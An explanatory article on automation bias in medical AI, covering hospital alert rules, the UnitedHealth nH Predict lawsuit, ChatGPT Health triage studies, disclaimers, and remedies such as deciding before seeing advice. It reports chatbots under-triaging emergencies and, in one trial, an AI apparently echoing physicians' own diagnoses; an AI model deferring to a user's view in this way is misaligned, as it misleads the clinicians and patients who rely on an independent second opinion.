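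This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. If Hart's account is accurate, the software only raised an alert. A protocol called for fluids in response to the alert, and a senior colleague told Hart to follow it. Hart then had to defy a colleague to reject advice, and the patient was fortunate that a physician was within earshot.

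Some rules of this kind are easier to defend. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, according to Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at its hospital in Modesto, California. He estimates that about half are false. He told the magazine of National Nurses United (2024), the largest American nurses' union, that following up false alerts could take close to an hour that he could have spent with sicker patients.

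Kaiser told Scientific American that decisions remain with its care teams and that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. 404 Media reported in 2024 that Kaiser credited its alert system with saving an estimated 500 lives a year. If Kaiser's own estimate is roughly right, the duty to check every alert may be part of the reason. An alert that is right half the time is much more reliable than the sepsis and cardiac arrest alerts described earlier.

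Mitchell describes a Kaiser rule that requires staff to look at the patient but lets them decide what to do next, whereas the St. Rose protocol Hart describes prescribed the treatment. Requiring a second look takes time, but it can stop a tired nurse from dismissing a correct alert. Requiring treatment also removes the chance to catch an incorrect alert.

### How common are these rules?

The best available figures come from unions, which are campaigning on the issue. In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 31% said they were not allowed to override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 17% could override it themselves. The nurses who said they were not allowed to override it number about 78, or 7%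 of everyone surveyed.

In early 2024 National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 members. Among nurses whose hospitals used scores to predict patients' outcomes or complications, 40% said they could not modify a score to reflect their own judgment. Among those whose hospitals used devices that assess things such as pain or wounds from images or sound, 29% said they could not change the assessment.

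These answers do not show that 40% of nurses had to act on scores they thought were wrong. Nurses can't edit laboratory results either, and there are good reasons to keep a tool's original output. The questions about editing did not measure the more important issue of whether nurses can record a different judgment and act on it. Nurses with bad experiences may also have been more likely to respond.

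*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Wells and Park conclude that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. They cite the union's 2024 survey and Schellmann's article for this claim, so the report should not count as separate confirmation.

Pressure to comply may also make nurses worse at judging a tool. Clinicians warned the *Wall Street Journal* that staff who face penalties for overriding an algorithm will come to rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who has trained nurses for years at a Michigan hospital, said newer nurses often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. If so, a hospital could relax its rules and still find that few nurses disagree with the tool.

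National Nurses United wants nurses to have the right to override software when clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline. Euronews (2025) reported that the union had helped organize more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals over this and other demands about AI. In the model above, such a right would reduce B but leave o unchanged, because a nurse who doesn't fear punishment may still have no time to call a doctor.

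### A predicted length of stay

The most prominent legal dispute over advice of this kind concerns insurance. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, some members need weeks of care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, developed nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care they will need. UnitedHealth describes the tool as a guide. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 allege that its estimates overrode physicians' judgment and determined when coverage ended.

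The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the injury and that the plan did not cover Lokken's care after the denial, but denies the central allegations.

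The complaint's most relevant claim comes from an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgment, and if it applied to an average, an employee who extended one patient's stay would have had to shorten someone else's. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, as Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports.

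The complaint does not support the 90% error rate that many accounts of the case attribute to nH Predict. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that the figure is the share of denials reversed after patients challenged them, and that only about 0.2% of patients did. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Across the industry, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed in 2023, which is worrying but is not evidence about one algorithm.

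No court has decided whether the algorithm controlled anyone's coverage. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plaintiffs argue that plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians, so the surviving claims depend partly on who really made the decisions.

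In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, including any that show whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' judgment. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that this order does not decide the merits either. The court has not certified the case as a class action. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the plaintiffs have until December 31 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in September the court extended one of the earlier deadlines and asked the parties to jointly propose further extensions.

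Two reports in June 2026 from the inspector general of the US health department found that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health denied several kinds of care after hospital stays more often than their peers. Both reports flagged naviHealth's role, according to *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian* (Becker's Payer Issues). The reports made no findings about what caused the denials, and a high denial rate could reflect the algorithm, the company's own policies or stricter reviewers.

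An insurer's decision about what to pay for usually takes longer than triage, the patient can appeal it, and the insurer saves money by refusing. A patient in an emergency department has minutes and no formal appeal. But the alleged method would work equally well at a triage desk. A department could call its acuity score advisory and report each nurse's agreement rate to a manager every month, which would have much the same effect as forbidding overrides.

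### Laws that require a human decision

Several US states have responded by requiring a clinician to make coverage decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so. An insurer's tool must also use the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on group data. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas went further that year and barred automated systems from making these denials, even in part.

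These laws would probably not have helped Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules already required a physician or another suitable professional to review any denial made on medical grounds before the plan issued it. If the plaintiffs are right, nH Predict controlled coverage despite that requirement.

No published study appears to have measured whether the new state laws reduce wrongful denials. A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, gives some reason to doubt that they do. According to the complaint, which Cigna disputes, a system called PxDx let the company's doctors reject claims in batches, which Potter estimates took about one second per claim. The case comes from California, which had already required a licensed clinician to make medical denials for about two decades when it passed the new act. If the allegation is true,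 a doctor approved every denial but had no time to open the patient's file.

Arizona's requirement of independent judgment addresses this problem more directly than a signature requirement, but it is harder to enforce because regulators can't observe judgment. They can, however, check how long reviewers spend on each case, how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendations, and how many denials are reversed on appeal. California's act opens insurers' tools to inspection, which could let regulators ask for these records.

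## Does the label protect patients who get the advice directly?

Health chatbots carry much the same label as hospital triage tools, but they give their answers straight to the patient, without a clinician involved. NHS 111 Online, which runs on NHS Pathways, does this too. The patient has to notice any mistake without medical training, perhaps while frightened or in pain. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who did not.

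### The wording on ChatGPT Health

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps to ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI described it as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI also wrote that physicians had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Advice about how urgently to see a clinician is triage, even if it is not meant as diagnosis. The wording may also matter legally, because a tool that advises patients directly cannot use the US exemption for decision support.

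At first only a small group of early users had access to ChatGPT Health, but OpenAI opened the health features to all American adults on July 23. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives ChatGPT Health about 40 million daily users, but Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) shows that the figure is for ChatGPT as a whole. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encouraged people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. That advice is reasonable for someone asking about a cholesterol result but less useful to someone asking whether to see a doctor at all.

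### 960 answers in three days

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing the tool two days after the announcement. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 30 written cases, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers ran each version in 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as a companion's comment playing down the symptoms. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

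Where the physicians had agreed on a single correct level, the chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that could stay at home. The study's abstract instead gives the shares it answered correctly, 48% and 35%. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), the chatbot sent none of the home cases to the emergency department, so over-triage mostly meant an unnecessary appointment. Over-triage of these cases was much more common without measurements (95%) than with them (34%), and most people at home have few measurements to offer.

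The figure for emergencies comes from 64 answers about two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In one asthma version, the patient had low oxygen and had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The chatbot repeatedly recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

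After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and the tool got all 128 of those answers right. Combining the two sets would lower under-triage to 17%, but neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real life, because the researchers chose the conditions. The difference between the two sets is more informative, because the tool failed mainly at recognizing that an illness is getting worse, and people need more help with that than with recognizing a stroke. The 28-year-old with abdominal pain could need that help an hour before her blood pressure falls.

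The chatbot's stated confidence would not have helped a patient spot the errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for incorrect ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant link between confidence and accuracy when they compared answers to the same case.

### A reassuring companion and a missing banner

The study's most quoted odds ratio, 11.7, measures the effect of remarks such as a companion playing down the symptoms. It applies only to borderline cases, in which the physicians accepted either of two neighboring triage levels. In those cases, the tool's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with such a remark and 3.3% without one. The odds ratio is higher than these percentages imply because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases.

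This result is less alarming than it sounds. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care, but nearly all of those must have stayed within the range the physicians had accepted, because only three of the 480 borderline answers fell below it. In clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, the remark did not significantly change the rate of under-triage.

ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner directing people at high risk of suicide to the 988 crisis line, but it did so inconsistently. For a patient who was thinking of suicide and had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included laboratory results and vital signs. Across seven suicide scenarios, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers.

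Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, told Mount Sinai that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". "Inconsistent" describes the full results better, though patients could not rely on the alerts either way. The banner appeared in 17% of answers about patients who had identified a method and 20% of answers about those who had not, a small difference across so few scenarios.

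Written advice can be right even when the banner is missing. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested the chatbots' recommendations on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, always by recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In 97% of all their errors, they recommended more urgent care than the case needed. However, each message contained every fact needed for the decision, and somebody in a crisis may not provide them all.

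### How much of the 52% comes from the test?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the Mount Sinai study's design was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". The company said in Medical Economics that the tool is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers had told it to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask for more information. One of the study's peer reviewers also thought the prompts were unlike anything a real patient would write.

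In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the original cases. They changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately.

| Question | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
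| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

The 17% does not show that the later models were better than ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only the basic version of each case, and ChatGPT Health had made one mistake on the four basic versions that were emergencies (25%).

The models scored worse when they could answer freely, although OpenAI's objection might suggest the opposite. This was mostly because of how they phrased their advice. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The graders had to score the main recommendation, so they often counted this as a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. The physician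 who audited a sample of the answers considered this advice appropriate, and also disagreed with Mount Sinai's physicians that the asthma case was an emergency.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often chatbots endanger patients. But 60% of the free-text answers were conditional in this way. Such advice leaves the last step of triage to the patient, who has to take the reading, understand it and act on it. Neither study tested whether patients can do that, and neither let the models ask a question and receive a reply.

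The chatbots have also improved since January. Mount Sinai's study log lists a small version of GPT-5 as the model behind ChatGPT Health. By July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or referrals less often than physicians who had unlimited time to write their answers. That comparison measures the quality of the answers, but patients can still ask the wrong question or do the wrong thing next.

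### What went wrong between people and models

Bean and colleagues measured those two steps in 2024. They asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models, all since replaced by newer ones. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

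| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

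Some of the loss occurred because participants gave the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out important information, and participants added further symptoms later in only seven of the 16. The models could also respond very differently to small changes in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

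Participants also left at least half of the models' correct suggestions unused. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer in only about a third of cases. The models suggested 2.2 possible conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so they were barely better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

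The joint miss rate changes when patients use the tool themselves. When a nurse uses a tool, the record usually supplies the same vital signs whether or not the nurse understands them. A patient using a chatbot also supplies the evidence, so the tool's sensitivity depends on the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the 28-year-old types "stomach ache" and does not mention her last period, the chatbot may miss the possible ectopic pregnancy, and she is unlikely to catch the omission because she did not know the date mattered.

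Clinicians deal with this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66. Newer models are better at asking for missing details, which could narrow the gap that Bean and colleagues found, but researchers would need to test this with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants had.

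The experiment is limited because its participants were not ill. Somebody with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains, and may care more about getting the answer right. Still, leaving the decision to patients, as the label does, assumes that they can recognize good advice, and these participants often could not.

### Do disclaimers change what patients do?

Chatbots now rarely state that they are not qualified to give medical advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tracked such disclaimers in models released between 2022 and 2025. Only 1% of answers from the 2025 models included one, according to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*. The researchers worry that without disclaimers, users may overestimate the answers' authority, as Morton reports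 in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*.

The models had largely stopped describing their own limits, but they still referred people to doctors. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis et al., 2026) tested four models on 227 real patients' questions in July 2025 and found that 97% of the answers advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. Sharma and colleagues did not count such advice as a disclaimer, so the two results are compatible. Both studies predate the models that people use now.

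Referrals were more urgent for more serious questions, so they carried some information. But 88% of GPT-4o's answers told the user to see a professional regardless of how the symptoms developed. A third of the questions were low-urgency, so at least 65% of those must have received such a referral. A patient who gets the same advice about a sore throat and a swollen leg has some reason to ignore it, much as a nurse has reason to dismiss an alert that is usually false.

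The evidence on whether disclaimers change behavior is indirect. Reis and colleagues cite research in which warning messages affected whether people complied. They also cite research in which people judged identical medical advice more critically when they believed it came from AI. But judging advice more critically may not change what people do, since the radiologists who rated AI advice lower were no less likely to follow it. A reviewer of the Mount Sinai study pointed to an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which people were as likely to act on bad medical advice from a chatbot as on good advice.

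Even if people heeded a disclaimer, it would not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears beside both. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people they can stay at home and is wrong about 20 of them, and a disclaimer persuades one in ten to see a doctor anyway (these numbers are invented). If people cannot tell which answers are wrong, about 2 of the 20 who need a doctor will see one and the other 18 will stay at home, while about 98 people will see a doctor unnecessarily.

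A disclaimer may protect the company more than the patient. On July 22, 2026, a former pastor named Scott Winters sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had dismissed his dizziness and blood pressure swings as "not something dangerous". According to the complaint, described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026), the chatbot told him he would need eight to ten more episodes before his symptoms became a serious concern. He delayed treatment for about six weeks and nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI disputes his account of why he delayed, and its spokesperson said ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT told Winters not to worry about his symptoms despite a general warning not to rely on it.

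## What helps people catch a tool's errors?

Having nurses record their own grade before they see the software's is probably the best remedy for a busy triage desk. It takes almost no extra time, and it creates the records a hospital needs to find out whether nurses catch the software's errors. The evidence that it prevents errors is mixed, but some of the alternatives have side effects. For example, a tool that gives no advice when it is likely to be wrong can lead clinicians to leave patients untreated.

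### When a tool withholds its advice

One way to stop people from following wrong advice is to hide it. In selective prediction, software withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the user. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

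Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can all cause it, alone or together, so for each case clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. They handled the first three cases without AI. In the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the software replaced scores that were likely to be wrong with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the rest.

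| Decisions for which the AI's prediction was likely to be wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses that were correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Overall treatment accuracy was not significantly lower than without AI, but the increase in missed treatments was significant. Diagnostic accuracy, the planned main outcome, recovered almost completely. Treatment matters more to patients, but the treatment results deserve a little less weight because they were not the main outcome.

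When the tool deferred, meaning it gave no score for a disease, clinicians decided differently than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, or the diseases with scores may have come to mind more easily. Suppose the tool gives pneumonia a score of 90 and defers on heart failure. The clinician now has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for another. Clinicians in this group had to confirm that a deferral meant nothing either way before they could continue with the survey, so a direct explanation did not solve the problem.

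A triage tool that left the grade blank for the 28-year-old with abdominal pain could have the same effect if the nurse took the blank to mean that nothing looked alarming. The software might be safer if it requested a second look whenever it left a grade blank, but the experiment did not test that.

The experiment also gave selective prediction an advantage that no real tool has. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to choose which predictions to withhold, so about nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real tool must rely on something like its own confidence. In the Swedish ambulance trial, the model was right 67% of the time even when its confidence was low, so withholding its low-confidence advice would have removed about two correct recommendations for every wrong one.

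Another weakness is that the cases without AI always came first. Tiredness could therefore explain some of the difference between the first column and the other two, but not the difference between the two AI groups.

On the remaining decisions, where the AI was usually right, accuracy was 76% without AI and 81% to 83% with it. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions of each kind, comes to roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with selective prediction. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore see an improvement and could overlook the missed treatments.

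Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (from 66% to 48%) than among physicians (from 62% to 52%). Clinicians who had never used decision support missed 30% of needed treatments without AI and 43% when the tool deferred. Among those who had used it before, the rate barely changed, from 35% to 37%. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

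### A colored warning

A tool can also show a warning about how far to trust its advice. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosis diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the others also saw a two-part nudge.

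The first part was a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a colored signal for each case. According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, ratings of 95%, 85% and 80% average about 87%, which would produce a red signal if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%.

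Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure averages all six cases, so it doesn't separate the nudge's effect when the advice was wrong from its effect when the advice was correct. If the nudge had no effect on the cases with correct advice, the gain on the flawed ones would be about 15 points. That gain would have to be larger if the nudge also made physicians doubt correct advice.

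The trial did not test the two parts of the nudge separately. The reminder seems unlikely to help much on its own, because it is the same for every case and, like a disclaimer, cannot show which advice is wrong. The colored signal can, if the three models detect the error. They may detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, especially since one of the three was GPT-5.1 itself. A green light beside a wrong level 3 could also do more harm than no light.

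A nurse can read a color signal in a second, so it would suit a triage desk if nurses acted on it. But the Swedish dispatchers largely ignored a similar signal. A red signal might work better if nurses had to respond to it, for example by repeating the vital signs.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions make people think before they accept an answer, often by asking them to commit to their own decision first. According to earlier research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But three of them failed to reduce it among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective measures were often those users found frustrating or cumbersome.

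In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but the physicians who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

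This result doesn't show that deciding first is a bad idea. The AI scored 87% on its own, and the researchers did not plant errors in its answers. When advice is that good, anything that makes people hold on to their first opinion will tend to lower their scores. Deciding first is meant to help when the advice is wrong, and the trial provides little evidence about that. Seeing the AI's analysis did lower physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, but it raised them in 52.

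When physicians in the trial answered first, the AI could read their answers before giving its second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was apparently echoing the physician. A hospital can avoid this by having the software grade each patient without access to the nurse's grade.

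People who decide first may also reject good advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists who made a diagnosis and then reviewed an AI's suggestions corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial errors. Deciding first also doesn't guarantee that people keep a correct answer. The dermatology physicians who gave up 17 of 48 correct answers had all committed to an answer before they saw the model's.

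Time pressure may worsen the mistakes people make when using a tool. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. A time limit did not make experts more likely to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one, but when they did so under a time limit, their errors were larger.

Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial took more than ten minutes per case, whereas triage nurses have about three to five. It is still practical for nurses to decide before seeing the software's answer, because they have to choose a grade anyway. The software only has to hide its answer until the nurse has entered that grade. The main risk is that a hurried nurse will enter any grade just to see the answer.

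### Showing reasons

American law assumes that clinicians can judge a recommendation better if they can review its basis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how much the form of an explanation matters. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

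Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures cast doubt on this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30% of the time and the single diagnosis 31% of the time. The advantage must have come largely from other sources. One was that GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to reason step by step (80%) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%).

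Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following its top suggestion in 80% of the cases where that suggestion and its explanation were wrong. This is perhaps because a list of five suggestions looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Each kind of advice was wrong in only a handful of the 20 cases, so these percentages are rough.

Citations can help people accept correct advice. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the model's correct one 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. The model's advice led physicians to correct 110 errors and abandon 23 correct answers.

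*AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. The step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 averaged 189 words, which would take most people close to a minute to read, a large part of a three-minute triage. A short explanation such as "Heart rate 120, blood pressure 92/50" takes a few seconds to read, and the nurse can check it by looking at the monitor. But it covers only what the software used, so it cannot remind the nurse to ask about the patient's last period if the date is not among the inputs.

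### Training, second checks and escalation

Training takes no time at the triage desk, which may be why hospitals like it, but its record is weak. In the 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 20 hours of instruction did not prevent the harm. Practice with wrong advice might work better than lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a chatbot exercise. However, the nurses in the online pilot described earlier saw the right answer after every case and still accepted half the errors.

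A second, independent triage would catch some of the errors that the first nurse misses. At four minutes per patient, repeating triage for 100,000 visits a year would take about 18 hours of a nurse's time every day. Repeating it only when the nurse and the tool disagree would take less time. In the earlier invented example, where the tool was right for 85% of patients and the nurse for 90%, they disagreed about 22%. Repeating triage for those patients would take about four hours a day, but it would not help the 1.5% of patients whom both got wrong.

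The second person should not see the first two grades, or the check will not be independent. It also matters whether the second person may lower a grade. On the 111 helpline, clinicians who called patients back gave a lower priority to many who were soon admitted to hospital. If a department instead always used the more urgent of two grades, the second check could not introduce new under-triage, but over-triage would increase. If the nurse and the tool each wrongly gave an urgent grade to 10% of the patients who could wait, and their mistakes were unrelated, 19% of those patients would get an urgent grade.

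A right to escalate, the quickest of these remedies to use, lets the nurse raise a patient's priority without asking permission or giving a reason. In the earlier model of blame, if a mistaken escalation brought a tenth as much blame as accepting a wrong grade, the nurse would have reason to escalate at about a 9% chance that the tool was wrong, close to the 5% threshold that best served the patient. The hospital could still require a written reason for lowering a grade, where a mistake is more dangerous.

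This right is useful only if the nurse has doubts and, unlike in Oliver Shelley's case, somebody is available to respond promptly.

### Running the tool unseen

Before launch, a hospital can run a tool on its own patients without showing staff the results. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second sepsis model this way. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) says hospitals can use such silent trials to measure a tool's performance locally, choose thresholds and test whether the tool fits into the workflow. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that no formal guidelines exist for them. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which describes the review, hospitals run these trials and measure their results in very different ways.

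At triage, a silent trial can also show whether nurses and the tool miss the same patients. In the invented department with 200 critically ill patients, the tool missed 30 and the nurse alone missed 40. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss 6. Suppose the silent trial found that both had missed 20. Then nurses who had never seen the tool's advice would have caught only 10 of its 30 misses, and they are unlikely to catch more once they see its grades. The hospital would learn before launch that it could not rely on nurses to catch the tool's errors.

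A silent trial cannot measure deference, because nobody sees the advice. For that, a hospital has to test the tool and its users together.

### Testing the tool and its users together

Written cases are the cheapest way to test whether people catch a tool's errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used a randomized crossover design, in which each of 101 physicians answered six cases and served as their own comparison. A hospital could run a small version with its own triage nurses and include cases where the tool is wrong.

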